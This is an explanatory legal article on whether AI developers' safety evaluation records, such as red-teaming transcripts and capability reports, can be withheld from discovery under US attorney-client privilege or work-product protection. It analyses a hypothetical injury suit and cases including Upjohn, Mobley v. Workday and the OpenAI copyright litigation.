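# Whether AI developers' safety evaluations could qualify for attorney-client privilege or work-product protection

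## What do safety evaluations produce, and what do the two legal protections cover?

Before releasing a large AI model, developers run safety evaluations, which are structured tests for harmful abilities and unsafe behaviour. These include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful or forbidden output from a model, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could seriously help someone cause grave harm, such as by building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Developers use the results to train the model further, choose safeguards and decide whether to release it. They publish some of the findings and keep the rest in internal reports, logs and messages.

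When someone sues a company in the United States, the company ordinarily has to hand over such records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant, unprivileged material. Two protections let a party withhold material. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers, in part, material that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. How far either protection applies to a developer's evaluations is mostly unsettled. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, a Biden-era guide from the law firm Luminos.Law, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke wrote that they knew of no court that had ruled directly on red-teaming records. They judged that privilege would likely apply to testing that a lawyer directs to give legal advice, but they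 offered "no guarantees".

### How a developer tests a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more detailed safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. Under it, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. For each automated test, the company sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous level. The biology tests follow five stages of making a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools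 available in 2021. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive," such as red-teaming by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside firm.

Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it has not, or that it needs more testing. If the model has crossed one, the group also weighs a report on the planned safeguards. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to go ahead. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board may reverse it. Employees can request a summary of the results. When OpenAI releases a model, it also publishes a system card describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, but it reserves the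 right to redact or summarise what it publishes.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each new stage of development, with the advisory group and the board committee still in place. Accounts also differ on who runs the tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had handed the work to existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team and said that research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety, but on either account researchers run the tests.

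Evaluation results can quickly lead to a corporate decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. Officials may also learn about a model before the public does. OpenAI previewed the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models to the US government before their launch, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) then publicly reported that the company was treating all three models as High in biological and chemical risk.

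Anthropic circulates its findings more widely inside the company. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, which goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees get the unredacted text, and any outside reviewers get a nearly complete copy. A footnote lets Anthropic redact the reviewers' copy where sharing information would endanger its legal right to treat that information as confidential, though the company expects to do so rarely.

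Neither company gives lawyers a named part in running the tests or approving the results, but lawyers may still be involved. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes tests run by attorneys at the law firm DLA Piper, who write the prompts, score the answers for legal risk and report the worst ones to the developers.

### Six documents from one test

Suppose that a developer tests a new model for help with making a biological agent, a few weeks before the planned release. The test leaves six documents:

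1. The test protocol. The safety team writes it first and sets out the questions, the version of the model and the score that would count as a warning.
2. The raw transcripts and scores, which record every question, every answer and every mark.
3. An outside contractor's report. The contractor is a firm of biologists who spend two weeks red-teaming the model and write up what they got from it.
4. The capability report, in which the safety team summarises the results for the release committee and recommends safeguards.
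5. A Slack thread (Slack is a workplace chat service) in which researchers, a product manager and an in-house lawyer discuss the scores and the release date.
6. The lawyer's memo on liability. It analyses the company's exposure if somebody uses the model to do harm, and it quotes some of the scores.

The developer adds safeguards and releases the model with a system card that describes the test in a few paragraphs. A year later a man uses the model to help make a biological agent, and several people fall ill. They sue the developer, and their lawyers request all six documents.

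Plaintiffs want these records because an injury case often depends on what the defendant knew and what it did about it. Eichen and colleagues note that opponents may look for evidence that a developer knew of a flaw, particularly if they believe the developer ran the test and cannot show that it acted properly on the findings. A dated transcript in which the model corrects a failed laboratory step would show that the developer saw the hazard before release. The capability report would show that the findings reached the people who approved the launch, and the Slack thread might show that somebody asked for more time. Even the protocol is useful, because a question the team left out bears on how thoroughly it looked for hazards.

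Plaintiffs can check these records against a developer's public statements. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and quoted the company's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, as saying that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". A lawyer for an injured person would want the internal record behind an assurance like that. The record might also help the developer, because a thorough test followed by a prompt fix is good evidence of care, and a company may want to show a jury the favourable parts.

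In federal court, the default discovery rule favours the plaintiffs. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, part of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, allows discovery of any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on factors such as the stakes, the burden and each side's access to the information. In the hypothetical suit, all six documents look relevant, people's health is at stake, and only the developer has the test records, so the developer has to rely on privilege and work-product protection to withhold the documents.

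### Attorney-client privilege

No federal statute lists the elements of attorney-client privilege. The draft Federal Rules of Evidence that reached Congress in the 1970s included a lawyer-client rule, one of nine on particular privileges. According to the committee reports in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), Congress replaced all nine with Rule 501, which leaves privilege to the common law as federal courts develop it. Courts therefore word the test somewhat differently, but its core is stable. The privilege covers a communication between a client and a lawyer (or someone whose help the lawyer needs) that is made in confidence, kept confidential, and intended to get or give legal advice.

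Each element of the privilege poses its own difficulty for an AI company. The privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, which can still be discovered by other means, such as questioning employees under oath. For dual-purpose communications, made for both legal and business reasons, most courts look to the primary purpose. Eichen and colleagues explain that, to maintain confidentiality, a company may share privileged communications only with employees whose duties reasonably require access. That standard is demanding for a firm that circulates safety results to hundreds of staff.

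Courts also construe the privilege narrowly, because it keeps otherwise discoverable evidence from the other side. The American Association for Justice, the plaintiffs' lawyers' association, stresses this in its advice to members. It has an interest in doing so, but the principle is standard. Where the privilege applies, however, the protection is strong. Rule 26 excludes privileged matter from discovery even when the opponent badly needs it.

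### Work product

Work product has a written federal definition in Rule 26(b)(3), which covers documents and other tangible things prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial, by or for a party or its representative. Representatives include consultants, insurers and agents as well as attorneys, so a lawyer need not be involved. In *Terrell v. Memphis Zoo* (2018), for example, a federal court in Tennessee rejected the argument that emails were discoverable because no attorney had written or commissioned them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*.

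The hard part of claiming work-product protection is showing that the document was prepared in anticipation of litigation. In *Jeddo Coal v. Rio Tinto* (2018), another case summarised by McGuireWoods, a federal court in Pennsylvania held that nobody need have filed or even threatened a suit when the document was written. A developer's claim could still easily fail over how real the prospect of litigation must be, or over whether a document the company would have written anyway can qualify.

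This protection is also easier to overcome than the privilege. The plaintiffs can obtain work product if they show a substantial need for it and cannot get a substantial equivalent without undue hardship. If a court held that the raw transcripts were work product, the plaintiffs in the hypothetical could argue that nobody outside the company can rerun the test, because the version of the model that the developer tested, with its refusals removed, never left the company. Even if the plaintiffs make that showing, the judge must protect the mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories of the party's attorney or other representative concerning the litigation. That second layer of protection would matter most for the liability memo. Rule 26 separately protects experts whom a party hires in anticipation of litigation and does not plan to call at trial. The other side can question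 them about what they know only in exceptional circumstances.

### Claiming protection, and losing it

The party that wants to withhold a document has to prove that the protection applies. In *Howard v. John Moore* (2016), which McGuireWoods also notes, a company failed to persuade a federal court in Texas that its damages calculations were prepared in anticipation of litigation. A thin or ambiguous record therefore favors the plaintiff seeking the document.

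Rule 26 requires a party that withholds a document to claim privilege or work-product protection expressly and to describe the document well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing its protected content. Parties usually do this with a privilege log, a list of what they have withheld and why, although the federal rules do not require one, as Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) explains. Since December 1, 2025, the parties have had to discuss the form and timing of these claims when discovery begins. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* attributes the change partly to the problems caused when a log arrives just before a deadline.

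Some logs describe each document and others describe categories of documents, with the dates covered, the senders or recipients, and the protection claimed. Both kinds reveal some information. An entry for the hypothetical Slack thread would have to disclose that the conversation took place, roughly when, and who took part. The plaintiffs could then question those people about what they knew.

If the plaintiffs contest an entry, the judge can read the document before ruling without showing it to them, which is called in camera review. McGuireWoods notes an October 2015 decision in which a New York appellate court sent a dispute over a company's papers back for such a review. The court remarked that a judge might have to inspect some of the papers to tell whether they were prepared in anticipation of litigation.

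A company can also lose a protection through waiver, usually by disclosing the material or relying on it in court. According to Eichen and colleagues, a company can waive attorney-client privilege by disclosing material to an outsider with no common legal interest, intentionally disclosing it to a regulator, or circulating it too widely inside the company. A defendant who argues that it acted on its lawyer's advice gives up privilege over communications that bear on that advice. Courts often describe this as a ban on using privilege as both a sword and a shield, so the developer in the hypothetical could not safely show a jury only the reassuring parts of a privileged test report.

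Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly determines how far a waiver extends. When a party waives protection by disclosing material in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, the waiver extends to related material the party held back only if the waiver was intentional, both sets of material concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together. An accidental disclosure in those settings is not a waiver if the holder took reasonable precautions and acted promptly to correct the mistake. The rule would cover giving the contractor's report to a federal agency. It would not cover publishing a system card, at least on the rule's wording, because publication is neither a step in a federal proceeding nor a disclosure to an agency. The general law of waiver would apply instead.

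### State privilege law in injury suits

Under the second sentence of Rule 501, state law governs privilege in a civil case for any claim or defence that state law decides. Most injury claims, including negligence and product liability, arise under state law, and they often reach federal court only because the parties come from different states (diversity jurisdiction). The people in the hypothetical would probably sue on such claims, so even a federal judge would apply some state's attorney-client privilege to the Slack thread and the memo. Federal courts treat the work-product rule, Rule 26(b)(3), as procedural and apply it whichever law governs privilege. Rule 502 also applies in state-law cases.

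Deciding which state's law applies can itself cause problems. In *KJ-Park v. Match Group* (2024), the federal district court that covers San Francisco applied California law because diversity was the only basis for its jurisdiction. McGuireWoods' *Two Federal Court Decisions in Three Days Misapply the General Choice of Laws Rules in Diversity Cases* cites the case and argues that most federal courts get this short rule wrong. If a company has its headquarters in one state and the injured plaintiffs are in another, the choice of law might determine whether a document stays private.

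A suit can also combine state and federal claims. The Senate committee that reviewed the rule warned that a court would then have to consult two bodies of privilege law, and that the same testimony might be privileged on one claim but not the other. The committee proposed a different text to reduce the problem, but the final negotiators kept the House version, according to the committee reports that the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints with the rule.

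When the documents are created, nobody yet knows who will sue or where, so the in-house lawyer who joins the Slack thread can't know whether state or federal privilege law will apply. *A Very Tentative Proposal to Amend Federal Rule of Evidence 501* (2013), a post on the law professor's blog Dorf on Law, describes a similar problem for reporters and their sources. A reporter often cannot predict which law will govern a dispute, so the weaker protection undermines the stronger one. The post finds no general reason to treat attorney-client privilege differently.

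## Are test results confidential communications or unprotected facts?

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court stated that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. This rule is hard to apply to safety evaluations because a log of a model's answers looks like a record of facts, but a lawyer may have asked for the test and may need the log to give advice.

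### Upjohn v. United States

In 1976, accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, found that the subsidiary had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel opened an internal investigation. The chairman sent managers abroad a questionnaire about such payments, told them to treat the inquiry as highly confidential, and asked them to reply directly to the general counsel. Lawyers also interviewed the managers and about 33 other officers and employees. After the company reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Internal Revenue Service, the IRS demanded the completed questionnaires and the lawyers' interview notes.

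Many of the people who had answered were not senior. The federal appeals court applied the control-group test, under which a company's privilege covers only the senior people who decide how the company will act on legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It reasoned that a lawyer needs the facts before giving advice, and that middle- and lower-level employees often have those facts and can get the company into legal trouble through their actions. It also thought the test was too unpredictable, because nobody could be sure in advance who belonged to the control group.

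The Court held that the questionnaire answers were privileged. The employees had written to the company's lawyers on their superiors' orders, about matters within their own jobs, and they knew the company wanted legal advice. Top management did not have the information, and the company had kept the answers confidential. The Court declined to turn these features into a general test and left later courts to decide case by case.

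The privilege did not protect the underlying facts. An employee could not refuse to tell the IRS about a payment merely because he had described it to the general counsel. The IRS could not read his answer to the lawyer, but it could question him itself, and it had already interviewed about 25 of the employees. The Court accepted that the questionnaires would have been more convenient for the IRS, but reasoned that withholding them left the agency no worse off than if the employees had never written to the lawyers.

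Under the decision, a safety researcher at any level of an AI developer can consult the company's lawyer in confidence, at least where federal privilege law applies. State courts can apply a different rule. Illinois kept a version of the control-group test after 1981, so in a suit under Illinois law, a junior researcher's message to an in-house lawyer might not be privileged.

### Is a model's answer a fact?

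An ordinary test transcript lacks most of the elements of attorney-client privilege. A tester types a question about growing a pathogen, and a model produces an answer. Neither is acting as a lawyer, and the tester is not seeking legal advice.

A recent criminal case supports the same conclusion. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York rejected a claim of privilege over 31 documents that the defendant had generated with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, according to the discovery lawyer Phil Favro in *AI Governance*. Heppner used the model but did not develop it, so the case has little bearing on testing. The ruling does make it hard to argue that typing to a model is in itself a kind of legal consultation.

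The developer can still rely on Upjohn, where the Court protected managers' answers to questionnaires, though they were full of facts, because the managers had written them to inform a lawyer. If the developer's lawyer asks the safety team to write to her about what the model did, her copy of that message is a communication that the developer can withhold. The team's own log is still discoverable if the team made it for its own purposes.

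The question is harder when a lawyer orders the test and the only log is the one the testers produce for her. In Upjohn, the payments had happened whether or not anyone asked about them, but a model's answer to a particular question exists only because a tester asked it. The developer could therefore argue that the log is itself the communication, with no separate fact behind it. It could also argue, borrowing from the Supreme Court, that withholding the log leaves the plaintiffs no worse off than if nobody had run the test.

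The plaintiffs would answer that the model could already give that help before anybody tested it, much as a patient has a fever before a nurse takes his temperature. On this view the capability is the fact, and the log only records it. This seems the better account of capability tests, because a developer runs them to find out something about its product that would have been true without the test.

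The plaintiffs would still have to prove the fact without the log. They could question the testers under oath, although people who ran thousands of prompts a year ago may remember few of the answers. They could also ask for access to the model under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a party test or sample items in the other side's possession. But the developer would need to have kept the version it tested, and a judge might well hesitate to order access to a model that answers questions about biological weapons. The Supreme Court's assurance that the facts remained available was realistic for the IRS, which could simply interview the managers. It is less realistic when the facts concern the behaviour of a model that only the developer can run.

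### Bias tests in Mobley v. Workday

Only one court is known to have upheld a privilege claim over an AI developer's own test records. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software helps employers manage hiring, and that every application failed. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. He and the other plaintiffs wanted the company's bias tests, which check whether a tool treats some groups of applicants worse than others.

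The two sides had set out their positions a year before the ruling, in a May 2025 discovery dispute in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* in the Northern District of California. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's short order recorded the plaintiffs' argument that any privilege covered only communications about the data, not the underlying facts. Workday claimed attorney-client privilege and also argued that the data itself was work product because Workday's lawyers had to curate it. Beeler asked for fuller briefing, and the plaintiffs moved to compel production in April 2026.

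By then the plaintiffs had expanded the argument. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, they argued that data scientists had written the test code as an engineering product and that regulations, rather than lawyers, had set the test's parameters. They also said that a company could not make technical work privileged simply by putting a lawyer on a data file.

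Judge Beeler ruled for Workday in an order that the court filed on May 29, 2026. She agreed that the tests were relevant. Favro reports that she found they had some value as evidence of discrimination even if they were not the best evidence. But she held that the data, the code and the results were all privileged. The order turned on three representations by Workday, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, quote from it:

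- Workday's lawyers had curated the data that went into the tests.
- The overall purpose of the tests was to provide legal advice, and not to serve the business.
- Workday had not submitted the data to a regulatory body.

Judge Beeler wrote that Workday had shown more than "mere direction" by its lawyers. Workday supported its claim with a detailed declaration from an in-house lawyer and restricted access to the data, code and results to people who needed them for giving legal advice. She accepted that the code was technical but did not think this defeated the privilege, because the lawyers had guided the work so closely.

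The plaintiffs relied mainly on *Upjohn*. Judge Beeler accepted its rule about facts but thought the case was a poor comparison, because it concerned what employees had told lawyers, not datasets that lawyers had compiled. Houston Harbaugh reports that she preferred *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 decision by a federal court in Georgia. The *Suboh* court held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged. However, a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to organise and analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking, and those choices are privileged. Workday claimed protection for these choices, not for the raw applicant data.

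This reasoning is persuasive for the selected data and, with a little more argument, for the code, but less so for the results. If a test found that a tool gave older applicants lower grades, a lawyer may have chosen the comparison but did not choose the answer, and disclosing the answer alone would tell an opponent little about the lawyer's thinking. A better reason to protect the results, from Upjohn itself, is that somebody wrote them down to inform counsel. That reason protects the document in which the lawyer received the results, but leaves open whether the company must disclose the same finding in some other form.

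The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by giving an outside auditor the 2023 test data for Spotlight, a tool that grades how well candidates match a job. Judge Beeler rejected all three arguments. On the Fact Sheet, she held that merely mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed did not waive the privilege. Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who makes that argument risks losing the privilege over the underlying data.

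The Houston Harbaugh newsletter does not give the judge's reasons for her ruling on the auditor. Workday acquired Spotlight when it bought HiredScore in 2024, so the disclosure came from a business that Workday did not yet own. The passage of the order that the newsletter quotes also concerns a different product, Candidate Skills Match. Those circumstances would help explain why showing the auditor the Spotlight data did not remove protection from the other tests, but not why the Spotlight data itself stayed protected. Developers therefore shouldn't read the ruling as permission to share privileged results with auditors.

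The court did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, which give the federal government a demographic breakdown of a company's workforce, and its filings with the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which checks federal contractors' employment practices. Judge Beeler thought these documents were relevant to what Workday knew about disparities, because the company uses its own AI tools in hiring. Maatman and colleagues report this with page references to the order, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) gives the same account.

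A summary on the news site PYMNTS of an article by Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, reports that Workday also had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. This is hard to reconcile with other accounts, which say the court refused to compel the applicant data of Workday's customers because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. The summary may be restating the general rule that raw data is discoverable. The accounts that follow the order point by point are more reliable.

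The rule that facts stay available therefore gave the plaintiffs little help. Under Suboh, the raw applicant data was unprotected, but Workday did not control it. Some of the customers who did control it had already responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work out the problem.

District Judge Rita Lin reviewed the ruling and left it in place on June 24, 2026. Houston Harbaugh quotes her as calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". The second half of that phrase is the deferential standard that federal law sets for reviewing a magistrate judge's discovery rulings. Other courts can disagree with both judges. Workday does publish some test results. Its *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an independent analysis of Spotlight's grades that finished in March 2026,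 two months before the court let Workday keep its lawyers' tests private.

### Prompts and Slack messages in In re OpenAI

Eight months before the Workday ruling, OpenAI lost most of a similar dispute in New York. News publishers and authors suing it for copyright infringement wanted internal emails and Slack messages about how it trained its models and why it deleted data from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books. On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

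One of the records was a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's outputs, which resembles a red-teaming transcript more closely than anything in the Workday case does. According to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, OpenAI said that its employees and lawyers wrote the prompts after in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance for the product's outputs, and that the entries included requests for legal advice.

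Judge Wang held that the spreadsheet was a business document. It was not labeled privileged or even confidential, and it contained no comments or entries from in-house counsel. Two entries suggested contacting a lawyer, but she did not think this was enough. Lawyers' help in developing the spreadsheet did not make it privileged either.

She took the same approach to conversations among staff. She found that one of OpenAI's redactions in an email chain about training ChatGPT models covered only a general question from one non-lawyer to another. She also rejected claims over Slack messages about technical problems and risks in certain models, in which employees neither repeated legal advice nor applied legal principles to anything the company had done or planned to do. OpenAI also had to produce messages about model safety and training in which employees talked about not following legal advice,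 or asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, without saying what the advice or the question was.

Judge Wang did allow one redaction in the email chain and two in the Slack conversations because the text included earlier legal advice. Favro concludes that legal advice on technical questions about AI can be privileged, and he notes that the protected messages included lawyers' concerns about model safety and training.

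OpenAI also argued that the messages in one of its Slack channels were privileged because it had set up the channel, on its general counsel's instructions, for legal advice about copyright and its products. Judge Wang reviewed the messages one at a time, as she would have with emails, and upheld the claim for some and rejected it for others. MLex's *OpenAI must produce Slack messages about deleting Library Genesis, US judge says* (2025) reports that many of the messages contained no request for legal advice. D'Angelo's *In re OpenAI Inc Copyright Infringement Litigation* reports that, in a later dispute in the same litigation, the court found that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' communications about why it deleted the datasets.

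### Why the outcomes differ

Favro attributes the difference to what the lawyers did. Workday's lawyers guided the testing and curated the data so that they could advise the company. In his reading, OpenAI's lawyers had either no role in creating the spreadsheet or an unnecessary one. His explanation fits both rulings. Judge Beeler required more than direction by lawyers, and OpenAI could show little beyond that.

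Evidence probably mattered as much, and Workday's was better. OpenAI claimed that lawyers had written some of the prompts, which sounds a little like curation, but the spreadsheet did not show which prompts those were or why the lawyers had chosen them. Workday had a declaration explaining the lawyers' part in the tests, and the company could say that only people involved in legal advice had access.

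Judge Wang looked in each document for a request for legal advice or an answer to one, while Judge Beeler considered the purpose of the testing programme as a whole. Test code contains no request for legal advice, so Workday's code might not have qualified for privilege under Judge Wang's approach. OpenAI might have had a stronger claim to privilege over its spreadsheet if it had been able to describe a confidential testing programme designed by its lawyers. The next court to consider a developer's test records could follow either approach.

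Federal privilege law governed both cases because they involved federal claims, discrimination in one and copyright in the other. A court applying state privilege law in the hypothetical injury suit could find the rulings helpful, but neither would bind it.

### When biologists choose the prompts

A developer relying on the Workday ruling would have to argue that its choice of test prompts reveals legal thinking. That can be true when lawyers write the prompts, as DLA Piper's do, because the list shows which kinds of liability worry them. An opponent who read it would learn something about the legal advice to come.

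A biologist choosing prompts for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might include forty questions on producing an agent in quantity and five on choosing one, because novices usually fail at production. That selection reflects a judgement about laboratory work, just as a security engineer's choice of software for a model to attack reflects a judgement about software. The Suboh reasoning protects a choice because it can reveal the lawyer's thinking, and neither of these choices reveals how the company's lawyers assess a lawsuit.

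The developer could point out that Judge Beeler protected Workday's code even though data scientists, not lawyers, presumably wrote it. But she did so because lawyers had chosen the data and guided the testing for their own use. Both judges thought a technical test was not protected merely because a lawyer had asked for it.

The plaintiffs in Workday also argued that regulations had fixed the test's parameters, leaving the lawyers little to choose. The argument failed, but it could be stronger against a developer whose safety framework sets out in advance what the company will test for. OpenAI's tests, for example, follow five stages of making a biological threat, which the company publishes. Producing test questions arranged under those stages would reveal little of anyone's confidential thinking, especially a lawyer's.

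Lawyers and scientists could also share the work. A lawyer might ask for tests of the situations she expects plaintiffs to raise, such as a novice with some laboratory training or a user who claims to be a teacher, and leave biologists to write the questions. Her list of situations would then reveal some of her thinking, but the questions would mostly reveal the biologists' thinking. A judge who followed Suboh closely could order the developer to produce the questions and answers without her headings, notes or groupings, while one who followed the Workday order could protect the whole file, reasoning that the lawyer's choices shaped all of it. Whether the biologists count as the lawyer's helpers for privilege purposes is a separate problem, especially if they work for an outside firm.

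Courts have long considered the selection argument outside AI, mostly in disputes about work product. Favro notes that some have protected a lawyer's selection of documents because it could show what the lawyer thought about the case. The discovery software company Relativity describes a dispute that shows how a judge might resist the argument. The judge accepted that a report bringing together 37 years of veterinary records had been compiled for the litigation at a lawyer's request. But the records themselves looked like routine medical documents, and he cited a 1982 appeals court decision that work-product protection does not cover material assembled in the ordinary course of business. He also acknowledged that courts have sometimes treated a lawyer's compilation differently from the documents inside it.

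A developer's test logs could face the same objection. If the safety team asks every new model the same two thousand questions, a lawyer who later requests all the answers has not selected anything. If she picks out thirty troubling answers and sends them to the general counsel, her selection may be privileged, but the plaintiffs can still ask for all two thousand answers.

### The transcripts and the Slack thread

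In the hypothetical, the raw transcripts have none of the features that helped Workday. Scientists chose the questions, and the company used the answers to make a business decision, which makes protection harder to claim even when lawyers are involved. The developer may also have shown the results to a government agency before release, as some developers do. Under either judge's approach, the transcripts and scores would probably be discoverable.

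The developer would have a somewhat stronger claim to privilege if its lawyers had commissioned the test, chosen what to test for, and restricted the results to people who needed them for legal advice. But then the release committee could not freely use those results, and the developer would still need to find out whether its model was dangerous.

The liability memo has a much stronger claim to privilege because the in-house lawyer wrote it to give legal advice. Quoting the scores does not weaken that claim. The developer can withhold the memo, but not the log the lawyer took them from.

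The Slack thread would need the kind of sorting that Judge Wang did. The table shows six hypothetical messages from the thread and how each would probably be treated under her approach.

| Message | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher posts the biology scores. | Produce | The message reports test data and asks for no advice. |
| The product manager asks whether the release date still holds. | Produce | This is a business question. |
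| A researcher asks the lawyer whether releasing without another safeguard would expose the company to lawsuits. | Withhold | This is a request for legal advice. |
| The lawyer answers. | Withhold | This is legal advice. |
| The product manager repeats the answer to a colleague who needs it for the release decision. | Withhold | Judge Wang protected messages that repeated earlier legal advice. |
| The product manager proposes keeping the date whatever the lawyer thinks. | Produce | The message does not reveal what the lawyer advised. |

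The lawyer's presence in the thread does not protect the other people's messages, and neither would marking the whole thread "privileged." The wording of a message also matters. A researcher who writes "the model fixed a failed culture step, are we liable if we ship?" combines a fact with a legal question. The developer could withhold the message as a request for legal advice, but the researcher would still have to answer if the plaintiffs' lawyer asked what the model had done.

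The last message in the table could do the most damage at trial. A jury would read that the manager was willing to disregard a lawyer, but would not know whether the lawyer had warned of a catastrophe or merely suggested a change to the terms of service. The developer could correct that impression by disclosing the advice, but that would waive the privilege.

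## What happens when one evaluation serves both legal advice and a release decision?

In the hypothetical, the general counsel has to advise on whether releasing the model could expose the company to lawsuits, and the capability report is the best account of what the model can do. The release committee needs the same report to decide whether to release the model. If the developer later claims privilege over the report, a judge has to weigh the two purposes, and US courts disagree on how to do that.

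### The primary purpose

Most federal appeals courts that have faced the question decide whether a dual-purpose communication is privileged by looking at its primary purpose. The Ninth Circuit adopted this test in *In re Grand Jury* (2022) for federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and in other western states.

The case began with a criminal investigation of a company's owner. A grand jury subpoenaed the company and a law firm that represented him, and both withheld some documents. According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, the firm specialised in international tax, and the disputed communications were made both to get legal advice and to prepare the client's tax returns. Courts generally don't treat preparing a return as legal work, even when a lawyer does it. The trial judge found that getting legal advice was not the main purpose of the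 disputed documents. He let the firm black out the legal advice in documents that otherwise concerned tax returns, and he held the firm and the company in contempt when they still refused to comply.

On appeal, they asked the court to borrow the broader test for work product, which covers documents made because of expected litigation. The judges refused, reasoning that attorney-client privilege exists to encourage candid talk with lawyers about any legal matter, so it depends on why people communicated and not on whether a lawsuit was coming. They also worried that a broader test would lead companies to "add layers of lawyers to every business decision" to avoid scrutiny later. *In re Grand Jury* (2022), a case comment in the *New York University Law Review*, notes a similar accusation against Google. In March 2022, the Justice Department asked a court to make the company hand over documents,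 alleging that Google had included lawyers on routine business matters to claim privilege.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, a communication can have only one primary purpose. If the capability report served the release decision more than the general counsel's advice, attorney-client privilege would not cover it, even if she found it useful.

The opinion's reasoning about tax work applies quite well to safety testing. A client's wage figures are not privileged, but a lawyer's advice about what to claim on the return may be. A footnote quotes an older decision, under which a taxpayer shouldn't get more protection from investigators by hiring a lawyer to do what an accountant would normally do. No privilege covers a company's conversations with its biosecurity researchers, and on the same reasoning a developer could not create one by putting a lawyer in charge of the researchers' normal work.

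### One of the significant purposes

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., uses a more generous version of the test. It asks whether getting or giving legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the communication. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), Judge Brett Kavanaugh argued that finding the one primary purpose can be impossible when a company acts for two overlapping reasons.

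In 2005 Harry Barko sued his former employer, the defence contractor KBR, alleging that it and some subcontractors had inflated costs and taken kickbacks on military contracts in Iraq. He asked for the files of an internal investigation KBR had already carried out under its code of conduct, which its law department oversees. Defence regulations required contractors to have compliance programmes and to investigate possible wrongdoing. The trial judge read the files and ordered KBR to produce them, because he thought the company had investigated to comply with the regulations and its own policy, and would have done so even if it had not wanted legal advice.

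The appeals court overturned the order through a writ of mandamus, an exceptional remedy for correcting a clear error before a case ends. It held that the privilege can cover an investigation required by regulation or company policy, provided that legal advice was one of its significant purposes. It also held that in-house lawyers could lead the investigation, that non-lawyers could conduct interviews as the lawyers' agents, and that KBR did not have to use "magic words" when telling employees the purpose of the interviews. Barko could still pursue the underlying facts, but he was not entitled to KBR's investigation files.

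*Kellogg* is probably the most helpful decision for an AI developer. If the law or the developer's own safety framework requires a test, the developer can cite *Kellogg* against the objection that it was merely complying with the requirement. But KBR's law department was running an inquiry into alleged fraud, so Kavanaugh thought nobody could seriously dispute that the company wanted legal advice. A developer whose scientists run the tests would have to prove that it wanted legal advice.

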